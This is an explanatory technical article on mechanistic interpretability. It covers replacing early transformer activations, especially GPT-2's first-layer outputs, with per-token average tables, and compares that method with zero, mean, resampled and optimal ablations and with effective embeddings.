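# Replacing early transformer activations with per-token averages

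## What exactly is replaced, and by what?

Replacing early activations with per-token averages is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. The technique is used on transformer language models, which predict the next piece of a text from everything before it. Each layer of such a model computes a vector for every position in the text, and that vector depends on the word at that position and, in principle, on all the words before it. Researchers run the model over a large body of text. For each word, they average the vectors that an early layer produces wherever that word appears. They then rerun the model with the average in place of the computed vector, so "bank" enters the later layers as the same vector in a text about rivers and in a text about loans.

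If the model's predictions barely change, the early layers amounted to a lookup table with one fixed entry per token, at least in their effect on the later layers. If the predictions get much worse, the early layers had probably already added information from the context that the later layers rely on. How far either conclusion holds depends on what the researcher averages and where in the network they insert the average.

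### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each appearance of a token in a text is an occurrence of that token. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) make the same distinction using the example of "October", which is one vocabulary entry even though each occurrence in a corpus has its own position, context and vector.

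The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector. Every position then carries a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output back in. GPT-2 Small has 12 such layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026).

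Each layer has two parts, an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Write x₀ for the vector that enters the first layer, a₁ for what attention adds and m₁ for what the MLP adds. Then

a₁ = Attention₁(x₀)

m₁ = MLP₁(x₀ + a₁)

x₁ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁

and x₁ goes on to the second layer. The live activation is whichever of these vectors the model computes at one occurrence, in its actual context.

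Of the two sublayers, only attention can bring that context into a token's vector. Attention heads "are the only modules in transformers that move information across token positions" (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). An MLP applies the same map at each position separately (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024), so it can only rework information about other tokens that attention has already brought in.

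An attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 Small. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) write out the steps for GPT-2 in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by the square root of the head's width. GPT-2 and its relatives use a causal mask, which limits j to the current and earlier positions. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at i.

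Both sublayers first apply layer normalisation to their input. This subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift.

Dot products alone don't encode word order, so the model needs position information. GPT-2 adds a learned vector pᵢ to the embedding at position i. Most newer models use rotary positions, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls the most common strategy for standard attention. Rotary models leave the embedding unchanged and rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle proportional to the position, which makes the score depend on the distance i − j.

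After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The next-token loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. Halving that probability adds 0.69 nats to the loss. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, measured an average loss of 3.047 for GPT-2 Small on 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open replica of its training text. That corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 21 for the correct token.

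### The static table

Pick a site in the network and let h be the live activation there. The per-token mean for vocabulary token v is

T(v) = E[h | token = v],

the average of h over all occurrences of v in some corpus. The list of these means, one vector per token, is the static table. Adler and colleagues define the same quantity under the name of centroid. With the table in place the model receives T(v) wherever v occurs, whatever surrounds it. The global mean E[h] is cruder, one vector for all tokens and contexts together, and most of what the literature calls mean ablation uses it.

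A corpus of four occurrences with two-dimensional activations is enough to see the difference.

| Occurrence | Live activation | Per-token mean | Within-token deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank", first context | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| "bank", second context | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (0, −1) |
| "the", first context | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| "the", second context | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |

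The global mean of the four activations is (1, 0). Suppose the second coordinate separates the river sense of "bank" from the financial one. The table discards the variation in that coordinate but keeps the first coordinate, which separates "bank" from "the". The global mean discards the variation in both. It also weights each per-token mean by how often the token occurs, so it is closer to the means of frequent tokens. With 38 occurrences of "the" and two of "bank", it would be (−0.8, 0).

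No occurrence of "bank" in the example ever produced the vector (3, 0), and in real models too, an average can easily lie where no live activation does. This matters when a layer normalises its input. In a simplified version of normalisation that only divides each vector by its length, the two live vectors become roughly (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32), which average to (0.95, 0), while the table's entry becomes (1, 0). The layer therefore gets slightly more of the shared direction from the table than it got on average from the live vectors. The difference between applying a nonlinear map to an average and averaging the map's outputs is called the Jensen gap. Adler and colleagues found it small for the value computation in attention heads.

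For GPT-2 Small the table holds 50,257 × 768 numbers, about 38.6 million, exactly the shape of the model's own token embedding matrix.

### Three sites and the paths around them

The smallest intervention replaces only the output of the first MLP. The residual stream after the first layer is then

x₀ + a₁ + T(v),

where T holds the per-token means of m₁. The live attention output a₁ is still in the sum, and every later layer can use it. The replacement removes only the part of the MLP's output that varied between occurrences of the same token, in other words whatever the first MLP had made of the context that attention brought in.

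A stronger version replaces the whole residual stream after the first layer, so that x₁ itself becomes T(v). Averages add, so this table's entry splits into three parts:

T(v) = E[x₀ | v] + E[a₁ | v] + E[m₁ | v].

The last part is the vector stored in the MLP-only table. The two interventions differ in the other terms, which are still computed from the actual input when only the MLP output is replaced, but become averages when the whole stream is replaced. In the second case, the vector that the second layer receives at each position depends only on the token there. The second layer's heads can still collect information about which tokens came before, but only from the identities of those tokens, because any context the first layer had gathered is lost.

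Making the same replacement after layer k removes the effect of k layers of mixing between positions. This in effect leaves a shorter transformer, with the table as its embedding matrix and layer k + 1 as its first layer. The first k layers no longer need to run.

Induction heads use context that one table preserves and another removes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a pair of heads in different layers that continue a repeated sequence. After A B … A, they raise the probability of B. The earlier head copies information about the preceding token into each position. This lets the later head, at the second A, attend to the position whose predecessor was A and promote the token there.

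Suppose the copying head is in layer 1 and the induction head is in layer 5. Replacing the first MLP's output with a table preserves the copied information, because that information travels in a₁. Replacing the whole stream after layer 1 deletes it, because every B then has the same vector regardless of what preceded it, and the induction head has nothing to match against. If the copying head were in layer 3 instead, a table after layer 1 would do no direct harm, since the copying happens later, but a table after layer 4 would again delete the copied information.

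That last example assumes rotary positions. A rotary model applies the rotation in every attention layer, so a head above the table can still pick out the previous position. GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream only once, at the input, and a whole-stream table averages it away along with the context. In the first attention layer above such a table, two earlier occurrences of the same token have identical keys, so they receive identical weight however far apart they are. The only remaining information about order comes indirectly, from the causal mask. A bad result for a whole-stream table in GPT-2 can therefore come from lost position as much as from lost context. Researchers need to separate the two before drawing conclusions about meaning.

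All of this assumes that the researcher replaces the activations at every position. If only one position gets its table entry, later heads can still copy the context that early heads stored at neighbouring positions.

### Where the table is exact

The table changes nothing at a site where the live activation is the same at every occurrence of a token, because the within-token deviation there is zero.

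The simplest case is the input to the first layer of a rotary model. In the formulas *Translution* (2025) gives, the vector that enters attention is the token's embedding with no position vector added, and rotation applies to queries and keys but not values. This vector is the same wherever token v appears, so its average, T(v), is the embedding of v.

GPT-2 fails this test before any layer has run. Kamoda and colleagues write its input as the token embedding plus the position embedding pᵢ. The mean for a token v is therefore its token embedding plus the average of pᵢ over the positions where v occurred, and each occurrence differs from that mean by its own pᵢ minus the average. If a token appears once at position 5 and once at position 900, its mean includes the average of p₅ and p₉₀₀.

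How much the loss of position information matters depends on the question. It hardly matters for predicting how per-token means change from layer to layer, as Adler and colleagues do. Their prediction for GPT-2 after one layer had a cosine similarity to the true means of 0.989 when they started from measured input averages and 0.984 when they started from raw token embeddings, which leave out position entirely. It matters more for single occurrences of a token. GPT-2's first attention layer is biased towards nearby tokens, which Kamoda and colleagues trace to the position embeddings, and replacing the input activations with a per-token table would erase that bias.

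For a fixed marker at the start of every text, the per-token average equals the actual activation at every depth, in both GPT-2 and rotary models. Under a causal mask, the output at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including it, as *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) states formally, so the first token "attends only to itself" (*Universal interpolation for deep residual self-attention networks*, 2026). Every head therefore puts weight 1 on a vector that is identical in all texts. This makes the attention output constant, and therefore the MLP output too, and the same argument applies to each layer above. The average is exact only if the marker appears nowhere else. If the same vocabulary entry also separates documents in the middle of a context, those later occurrences can attend to other tokens, and the average mixes their activations with the constant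 vector from the first position.

Some architectures make a table exact by construction. *CodeFuse-13B* (2023) describes a rotary model whose attention and MLP run side by side on the same input, so that the first layer computes

x₁ = x₀ + Attention₁(x₀) + MLP₁(x₀).

When a transformer layer runs attention and the MLP in parallel, the first MLP receives only the token embedding, with no attention output, so a per-token table can reproduce that MLP's output exactly. A table for the whole residual stream is still an approximation, because the attention output varies with context, and so do the inputs to the MLPs from the second layer on. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports using this parallel arrangement mainly for speed.

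*MemoryLLM* (2026) goes further and computes the feed-forward outputs in all layers from token embeddings. These outputs can be computed once for the entire vocabulary and stored as lookup tables, and context affects the prediction only through attention. In an ordinary serial transformer, the first MLP's input already includes a₁, so a lookup table for that MLP is an approximation, and its accuracy has to be measured.

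### Ablation and simplification

Researchers make the replacement for two reasons. One is ablation, which removes some information to see whether the model needed it. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) does this with global means, replacing the first-layer heads' outputs with their averages over 1,000 samples. The mean squared error doubled, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the paper infers that those outputs depend little on the input. Using per-token means is a narrower test, because it keeps the token's identity and removes only the effect of its context.

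*All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studies mental arithmetic. It replaces the residual stream after several layers with its expected value given the token at that position, averaged over other prompts for the same kind of sum. These averages are more specific than corpus-wide per-token averages because they also fix the position and the form of the prompt. An operand's vector can still reflect that it is in an addition problem, but it contains nothing about the other numbers in that problem.

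Either result of such a test has more than one possible explanation. If replacing the first MLP's output changes little, context may have bypassed the table through a₁. Later components may also compensate for what the ablation removed, which McDougall and colleagues note as a complication for ablations in general. A large change could mean that later layers used the lost context, or that the average, like the (3, 0) of "bank", is a vector those layers never received in training.

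The other reason is simplification. Elhage and colleagues showed that in a small model, multiplying the embedding matrix, a head's value and output matrices, and the final output matrix produces a single grid with a row and a column for every token. The grid gives the effect of attending to any token on the score of any other, and computing it doesn't require running the model on text. For a head deep in a larger network, the raw embedding approximates the input poorly, so a fixed vector per token from an early layer can replace it.

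McDougall and colleagues did this for one late head in GPT-2 Small, using the output of the first MLP with attention removed, which they call the effective embedding. It depends only on the token and involves no averaging over contexts, but it serves the same purpose as a table entry. In the resulting grid, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten whose scores the head lowered most when it attended to them, which suggested that the head suppresses whatever it attends to. On real text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. The fixed vectors had therefore predicted the head's output fairly well, though McDougall and colleagues warn that their idealised account of where the head attends is less faithful.

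## How does a per-token mean differ from other replacements?

A researcher who wants to remove context from an activation can replace it with a per-token mean or with one of several other vectors. These replacements keep different amounts of the original input, so the same rise in loss means something different for each.

| Replacement | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Does the model need any contribution from this site? |
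| Global mean | The part common to all inputs | Does it matter that the activation varies? |
| Mean by position | Position | Does it matter that the activation varies among inputs at a given position? |
| Per-token mean | The token | Does anything besides the token matter? |
| Per-token mean by position | The token and its position | Do the other tokens matter? |
| Another random occurrence of the same token | The token, with details from an unrelated context | Can the later layers work with a real vector for this token from the wrong context? |

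Replacing a model's activations with zero is nearly the same as replacing them with their global mean when that mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies both replacements to the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical phenomena. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are close to zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the means often differ significantly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Zeroing a site in GPT-2 therefore also removes a constant that later layers may depend on, so the resulting damage is weak evidence about the role of context.

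Averaging by position suits prompts with a fixed format. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) stores a mean for each component at each position. For positions beyond the longest prompt in its sample, it uses the mean over all positions. Splitting a per-token table by position is harder. GPT-2 accepts 1,024 positions, so there are about 51 million combinations of token and position, and most of them don't occur in an ordinary corpus. A single prompt template has far fewer combinations, so Mamidanna and colleagues could average by both token and position in their arithmetic problems.

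An average over very few examples can also preserve the information it is supposed to remove. Li and Janson point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that when prompts differ in length, the "mean" at the last position of the longest prompt is just that prompt's own activation. They avoid this by pooling the later positions. A per-token table has the same problem when a token occurs only once and the researcher builds and tests the table on the same text.

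### What the mean minimises

Let W(v) be the within-token variance, the expected squared length of the within-token deviation for token v:

W(v) = E[‖h − T(v)‖² | token = v].

Now suppose a table stores some other vector f(v) for that token. The error h − f(v) is the sum of h − T(v) and T(v) − f(v). Squaring and averaging gives

E[‖h − f(v)‖² | token = v] = W(v) + ‖T(v) − f(v)‖².

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when f(v) = T(v). The per-token mean therefore has the smallest expected squared error of any function of the token alone, and that error equals the within-token variance.

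Replacing h with h′, the activation at an independent occurrence of the same token, doubles that error. Both vectors vary around T(v), and each contributes W(v):

E[‖h − h′‖² | token = v] = 2W(v).

The two replacements are at opposite ends of a scale, which is the number of occurrences averaged. A table that averages n independent occurrences of v has an expected error of W(v)(1 + 1/n) on a new occurrence. This error is 2W(v) when n = 1 and falls towards W(v) as n grows.

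In the four-occurrence corpus of "bank" and "the", the average squared error is 5.5 for zero, 4.5 for the global mean and 0.5 for the per-token means. Drawing a random occurrence of the same token, with replacement, gives an error of 1, which rises to 9 if the draw is from all four occurrences.

In return, resampling provides a realistic vector. An occurrence of "bank" receives (3, 1) or (3, −1), never the average (3, 0). The replacement should come from a different document, because two occurrences in one document usually share a topic and aren't independent. In GPT-2 it should also come from the same position or one nearby, since otherwise it includes the wrong position vector. Even then, only the individual vectors are realistic. Resampling every position independently puts vectors from unrelated texts side by side, in combinations that the later layers never received in training.

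### Lost context or a misleading vector?

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that later computation needed. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value, which can make the model process the input as if it were a different input, or in a way it never processed any training input. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) similarly distinguish lost contextual information from noise caused by activations outside their usual distribution.

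A realistic vector can still spoof the later layers by giving them false information. Li and Janson imagine a classifier that uses one component to tell its two possible inputs apart with certainty. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Similarly, inserting a "bank" vector with the financial meaning into a text about rivers misinforms the later layers.

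It helps to run both replacements, the per-token mean and the activation from an independently drawn occurrence of the same token. Neither contains information about the surrounding text beyond what the token itself provides, so both delete the same information. Any difference in loss between them must come from the vectors inserted.

If the per-token mean does clearly worse than resampling, later layers probably handle the averaged vector badly, because the resampled vector is further from the original on average and also carries a false context. If resampling does worse, later layers probably respond to the contextual part of the activation, and the wrong context makes their output worse. Resampling should do somewhat worse in any case. For small deviations, the divergence between the intact and altered predictions grows roughly with the square of the deviation, so resampling should cause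 about twice as much divergence as the mean if the model is about equally sensitive at every occurrence of the token.

When both losses are small, the later layers depend little on the context at that site, at least while context can still reach them by other paths. If both are large, the smaller loss is only an upper limit on the loss caused by deleting that context, because both replacement vectors may themselves increase the loss.

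Published resampling experiments mostly draw activations from other inputs without matching the token, but Li and Janson's results suggest that matching matters. They tested GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and on Greater-Than, where it completes an event's end year with digits that make it later than the start year. Resampling did relatively little damage in Greater-Than, where all prompts follow one template and two random prompts have the same token at most positions. It did much more in indirect object identification, where the templates vary. Li and Janson attribute the difference to conflicting information about which tokens are present. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only indirect support for same-token resampling.

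Experiments by Pochinkov and colleagues show that the effect of resampling depends heavily on where the values come from. They replaced a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The loss rose from 1.89 to 2.43 with global means, and to between 4.52 and 5.88 with resampled values. Those values came from random characters, random tokens or text that another model had generated, so the gap probably overstates the harm from using values from a real occurrence of the same token. Means also did not always give the lower loss. With 90% of neurons replaced in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, the loss was 11.32 with values from random tokens and 13.31 with means, though the model had largely stopped working by then (its intact loss was 3.75).

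### Why the closest vector may not give the lowest loss

Squared error counts every direction in the activation equally, but later layers may ignore some directions and be very sensitive to others. Suppose a later layer uses only the absolute value of the second coordinate of "bank". That value is 1 at both live occurrences, (3, 1) and (3, −1). The per-token mean, (3, 0), gives 0, which the layer never received from a live "bank". A table that stored (3, 1) would have twice the squared error but reproduce the layer's output exactly.

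According to Li and Janson, the mean is the best choice when the model's output is linear in the replaced activation, with coefficients that don't depend on that activation, and damage is measured as squared distance between outputs. They note that without linearity, the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute.

One alternative is to set each neuron to its most common value, taken from the highest peak in a histogram of its activations. Pochinkov and colleagues tried this after finding that some neurons have two peaks, which can leave the mean at a value the neuron rarely takes. With half the neurons replaced, the loss in Mistral 7B was 2.35 using peak values and 2.43 using means. In OPT 1.3B, another language model, it was 2.93 using peak values and 3.09 using means. These gaps are about as large as the variation between random choices of neurons, so the advantage is small at best.

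Li and Janson's optimal ablation searches for the best constant directly. It replaces a component A(X) with the vector

a* = argmin over a of E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction and M(X, a) is its prediction with a in place of A(X). L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predicted distributions are identical and grows as they separate. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

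a* is the constant that does the least average damage on a given set of inputs. On those inputs, it does at least as well as any replacement that is independent of the input, including zero, the mean and ordinary resampling. A random replacement can't do better in expectation, because its expected damage is an average of the damage each of its possible values would do as a constant, and none of those constants does less damage than a*.

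Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately on the name task to find out how much the choice of replacement matters. Each position had its own mean and learned constant, except the later positions, which shared one of each. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from a copy of the prompt with different random names.

| Replacement | Average divergence over components | Optimal constant's divergence as a share of this (median component) |
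|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resampled prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the typical component, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from the choice of constant, since the optimal constant contains no more information about the input than the mean does. On average over all components, mean ablation did more than eleven times as much damage as the optimal constant, which suggests that a few components account for much of the excess. Resampling roughly doubles the squared error but did only about 1.4 times as much damage as mean ablation, so squared error is a loose guide to the effect on predictions.

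Optimal constants kept their advantage when Li and Janson ablated most of the network. They searched for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task while constants replace the rest. For circuits of 1,000 connections out of 32,491 on the name task, the lowest divergence with optimal constants was 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. This time they used a single optimal constant for all positions, while the replacements in the other methods could still vary by position.

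A per-token mean can do better than the optimal constant, which is guaranteed to be best only among replacements that don't depend on the input. A per-token mean does depend on the input, through the token, and should do better wherever later layers rely heavily on token identity.

### One learned vector per token

A researcher can also learn a separate vector a(v) for each token, starting from T(v). If they replace one position at a time, the argument about averages holds for each token separately, so the best single vector for "bank" does at least as well as its per-token mean or a random draw from its other occurrences.

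When a full static table replaces the activations at all positions at once, the best vector for "bank" depends on the vectors assigned to neighbouring tokens, so the researcher has to train the whole table jointly. For the residual stream after the first layer of GPT-2 Small, this amounts to retraining the embedding matrix of the shortened transformer while keeping its other weights fixed.

The gap in loss between the learned table and the per-token means would show how much of the means' excess loss came from a poor choice of vectors. Any excess loss that remained after successful training would come from giving the later layers only token identities. But the learned table would no longer describe what the early layers compute. Li and Janson warn that even a single optimal constant may bring out mechanisms the model didn't previously use for the task, and a table with millions of adjustable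 numbers has far more freedom to do that. Rare tokens would also have few training examples, so the comparison needs held-out text.

Li and Janson propose a similar method that learns several constants for one component and replaces its output on each input with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. This tests whether the component sorts inputs into a few classes. It removes less context than a static table does, because the choice of constant can depend on the context.

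### Averaging over contexts or computing without one

A table can also store activations that aren't averages. In an isolated pass, the researcher runs each token through the early layers with only a beginning-of-text marker before it, and stores the result. The effective embedding of McDougall and colleagues also removes attention. If F(v, c) is the activation that the early layers compute for token v in context c, then the per-token mean is the average of F(v, c) over the contexts in which v occurs, while the isolated pass gives F(v, ∅), where ∅ is the empty context.

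Because of nonlinear layers, a token's mean activation can differ from its activation when the token is run alone, even if the effects of context average to zero. Take a unit in the first MLP that outputs max(0, z), where attention determines z. Suppose z is 2 in half of a token's contexts, −2 in the other half, and 0 when the token is run alone. The unit's mean output across contexts is 1, but its output is 0 when the token is run alone or when the unit is given the mean z.

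The per-token mean and the isolated pass can also differ without any nonlinearity, because an empty context isn't an average one. If z were 1 in half the contexts and 3 in the rest, the unit would behave linearly over that range and its average output would be 2, while the isolated pass would still give 0. Similarly, "Angeles" nearly always follows "Los", so its per-token mean includes the usual contribution from "Los", which the isolated pass leaves out.

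Running the model on a token alone requires no corpus and gives a vector even for tokens that never occur in one, but the input is unlike the text the model learned from. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) raised this objection in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, an early comparison of this method with averaging. They wanted fixed word vectors from BERT, GPT-2 and similar models that could be analysed with older word-vector tools. They obtained each word's vector either by feeding the word to the model alone or by averaging its vectors over many sentences. They then compared the similarities between the vectors with human ratings of 4,917 word pairs.

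Averaging did better than context-free vectors "by a substantial margin" on all four sets of ratings, and this held across the models tested. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) later said the context-free vectors performed "dismally". It also describes an earlier method that took the first principal component of a word's vectors across contexts. A principal component has a direction but no fixed length or sign, so both would have to be chosen before it could replace an activation.

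The 2020 comparison tested vectors for whole words against human judgements of meaning. Bommasani and colleagues didn't put the vectors back into a model, so their result doesn't settle which table would better preserve the model's predictions. Their scores do show how many contexts an average may need. For the 12-layer BERT, the correlation with human ratings on one set rose from 0.52 with 10,000 sentences, about five per word, to 0.70 with 100,000. At that size, the first quarter of the layers gave the best vectors. The best layer tended to be deeper with more sentences, which Bommasani and colleagues attribute to later layers having greater variance, so that their averages need more contexts to become stable.

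## Why might an early layer depend mostly on the current token?

The effective embedding that McDougall and colleagues used for one late head rests on the hypothesis that GPT-2's first MLP acts as an extension of the embedding. Under this hypothesis, the model looks up a token's vector, and the first MLP converts it into the form that later layers read, with little influence from the rest of the text. If this is right, replacing the first MLP's output with a per-token table should reduce the model's performance very little.

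Context can reach the first MLP only through a single attention sublayer, which can draw only on raw embeddings and, in GPT-2, position vectors. This sublayer can bring in the identities of other tokens, but no layer has yet computed anything about the sentence as a whole. Much of what a model needs to represent about a token is also the same in every text. For example, February is always the second month, so an early layer can compute that from the token alone.

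These reasons are not conclusive, because a head in the first layer can attend one position back and add information about "river" to the vector for "bank". One neighbouring word is often enough to determine a word's meaning.

### What an ablation of the first MLP shows

The hypothesis started with an informal observation that GPT-2's first attention sublayer seemed to matter little, while deleting the first MLP ruined the model's predictions and deleting other MLPs did not. The researchers who noticed this inferred that the first MLP's output held most of the information about which token was at each position. Similarly, McDougall and colleagues cite earlier studies of GPT-2 Small in which the first MLP's output often mattered more than the embedding when a computation needed the input token's identity.

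Damage from deleting the MLP shows that later layers need its output. It doesn't show that the output depends on the token alone. At any one occurrence, the output splits into three parts:

m₁ = μ + (T(v) − μ) + (m₁ − T(v)),

where μ is the global mean and the last part is the within-token deviation. Setting m₁ to zero deletes all three.

Suppose zero-ablating m₁ adds 5 nats to the loss in each of two models. In one, replacing m₁ with T(v) adds only 0.01 nats, so almost all the damage from zero ablation came from losing the constant and the token's identity. In the other, the same replacement adds 2 nats, because later layers also rely on context that the first MLP has processed. Distinguishing the two models requires a replacement that keeps the token's identity, since zero ablation gives the same result for both.

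In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) ran a similarly structured experiment on Llama 2 7B. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially into two pieces. Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector for the whole word. When the model had joined the pieces successfully, the cosine similarity was about 0.95. Zeroing the second layer's MLP output at the second piece reduced it to 0.78, and zeroing the first layer's MLP output had a comparable effect.

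Ablation alone would have made the two MLPs look alike, but they had different information to work with. Busigin and Pinter copied activations between words that shared their second piece but not their first. Nothing they copied from the first layer had any effect, while copying the second layer's attention output had a large effect. So the first MLP had received no useful information about the preceding piece, whereas the second MLP combined that information with the current token.

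The claim that the first attention sublayer matters little is more useful evidence, if it holds. Removing that sublayer's output leaves the first layer with

x₁ = x₀ + MLP₁(x₀),

which in GPT-2 depends only on the token and its position. If the loss hardly rose, the later layers would have shown that they can do without any context from the first layer. This would be a stricter test than a table for the MLP's output, since it also takes a₁ out of the residual stream. But the informal observation came without a loss figure, and Kamoda and colleagues found structure in GPT-2's first attention layer that would help it join word pieces. The sublayer probably does some work, and how much the later layers need that work is a question for measurement.

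### How the effective embedding works

In GPT-2 the live input to the first MLP is the sum of the token embedding e, the position vector pᵢ and the attention output a₁. The effective embedding keeps only e. The researcher takes the token's row of the embedding matrix, skips the attention sublayer, applies layer normalisation and runs the first MLP:

live output: m₁ = MLP₁(e + pᵢ + a₁)

effective embedding: MLP₁(e)

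Skipping attention keeps out information from other tokens, but it also removes attention output that doesn't depend on them. A head that puts part of its weight on the current position adds something that depends on the current token, and the attention sublayer may add much the same vector at every position. A per-token mean includes both contributions, so the table of means might still work well at a site where the effective embedding works badly.

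McDougall and colleagues stopped at the first MLP because, oddly, GPT-2 Small's loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044 nats, when they subtracted the raw token embedding from the residual stream just after that MLP had added its output. Later layers evidently didn't depend on the raw embedding, so they must have been getting the token's identity from what the first layer had added to the stream.

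This experiment shows that the token's identity survives in the first layer's output. It doesn't test the static table, because attention ran normally throughout and the first MLP's output was computed live, including any context it contained. A first MLP that mixed in a lot of context could produce the same result.

GPT-2's tied embeddings may explain why the raw vector is dispensable. The model uses one matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. If nothing came between the two steps, the score for token b after token a would be the dot product of their embeddings,

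score(b after a) = e(a) · e(b).

The dot product of two embeddings is the same in either order, so "Obama" after "Barack" would get the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". The score for repeating a token would be the squared length of its embedding, which is usually large. A raw embedding that stays in the residual stream therefore pushes the model towards repeating the current token. The first MLP can break the symmetry by converting the embedding into a different vector, so that later layers get a representation of the token that doesn't push the model to repeat it.

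McDougall and colleagues suggest only that tying the input and output embeddings may change how the model learns certain tasks, and they don't test this. Tying can't be the full explanation, since researchers have also found the first MLP's output useful in models with separate embeddings.

### Where the effective embedding falls short

McDougall and colleagues used the effective embedding to predict what their head writes and also to study where it attends. To simulate the model being about to predict a token, they set the head's query input to that token's output vector. For the keys, they used the effective embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the head gave its highest attention score to the token the query represented. This fits their account, in which the head finds earlier appearances of whatever token the model is about to predict and suppresses them.

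Since GPT-2's output vectors are also its input embeddings, the head might just have been matching similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues checked this by using effective embeddings for the queries as well. The match became much weaker, so the head seems to compare two different representations of a token, one used to predict it and one produced when it is the input.

The fixed vectors worked less well in real text. McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of predictions where the head was most useful. For each one, they selected the two tokens that received the most attention from the head, excluding the start marker. At those positions, they kept only the component of the head's key input that lay along the effective embedding. Attention to the selected tokens had averaged 0.21 before this change. It fell by a median of 0.09, and by at least 0.19 in a quarter of cases.

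This shortfall has at least two sources. The head is in the eleventh layer, so its live key input includes additions from ten layers, while the effective embedding stops after the first MLP. Some of those additions may depend only on the token. To include them, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on the same text with every attention weight set to zero except those on the start marker and the current token, and recorded the residual stream just before the head. They call this the context-free residual state. Computing it resembles running an isolated pass at each position of a real text.

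Using this vector instead of the effective embedding reduced the median drop in attention from 0.09 to 0.06. Later layers seem to add token-only information that the first MLP's output lacks, so a researcher studying a deep head should probably take the fixed vector from a later layer. The remaining drop suggests that the head also uses context. But the experiment covers only one head, on the predictions where that head matters most, and it measures attention rather than loss.

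### Use in other models

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used the same construction to look for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They multiplied each token's effective embedding by a head's value and output matrices, then by the model's output matrix. They counted a head as a successor head if the correct successor scored higher than every other member of the sequence for more than half the tokens. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

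The vectors contain general facts about tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, Gould and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the last digit of a numeral from its effective embedding. Without further training, the classifier also gave the right position in their sequence, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 other tokens such as months, days and letters. An early layer could supply this sort of information without reading the context.

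In Pythia, however, the effective embedding exactly equals the first MLP's live output, because the model uses rotary positions and runs attention and the MLP in parallel. Success in Pythia is therefore weak evidence about GPT-2 or Llama 2, where the effective embedding only approximates that output.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied the idea on a larger scale with a method called MAPS. For each head, they built a grid of scores between source and target tokens, then measured how often the head promoted the right target for relations such as country to capital. In five of their six models, including Llama-3.1 8B, they passed the source embeddings through the first MLP. In the sixth, Llama-3.1 70B, leaving the MLP out worked better, so even within one model family the first MLP's output isn't always the better substitute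 for a token's live vector.

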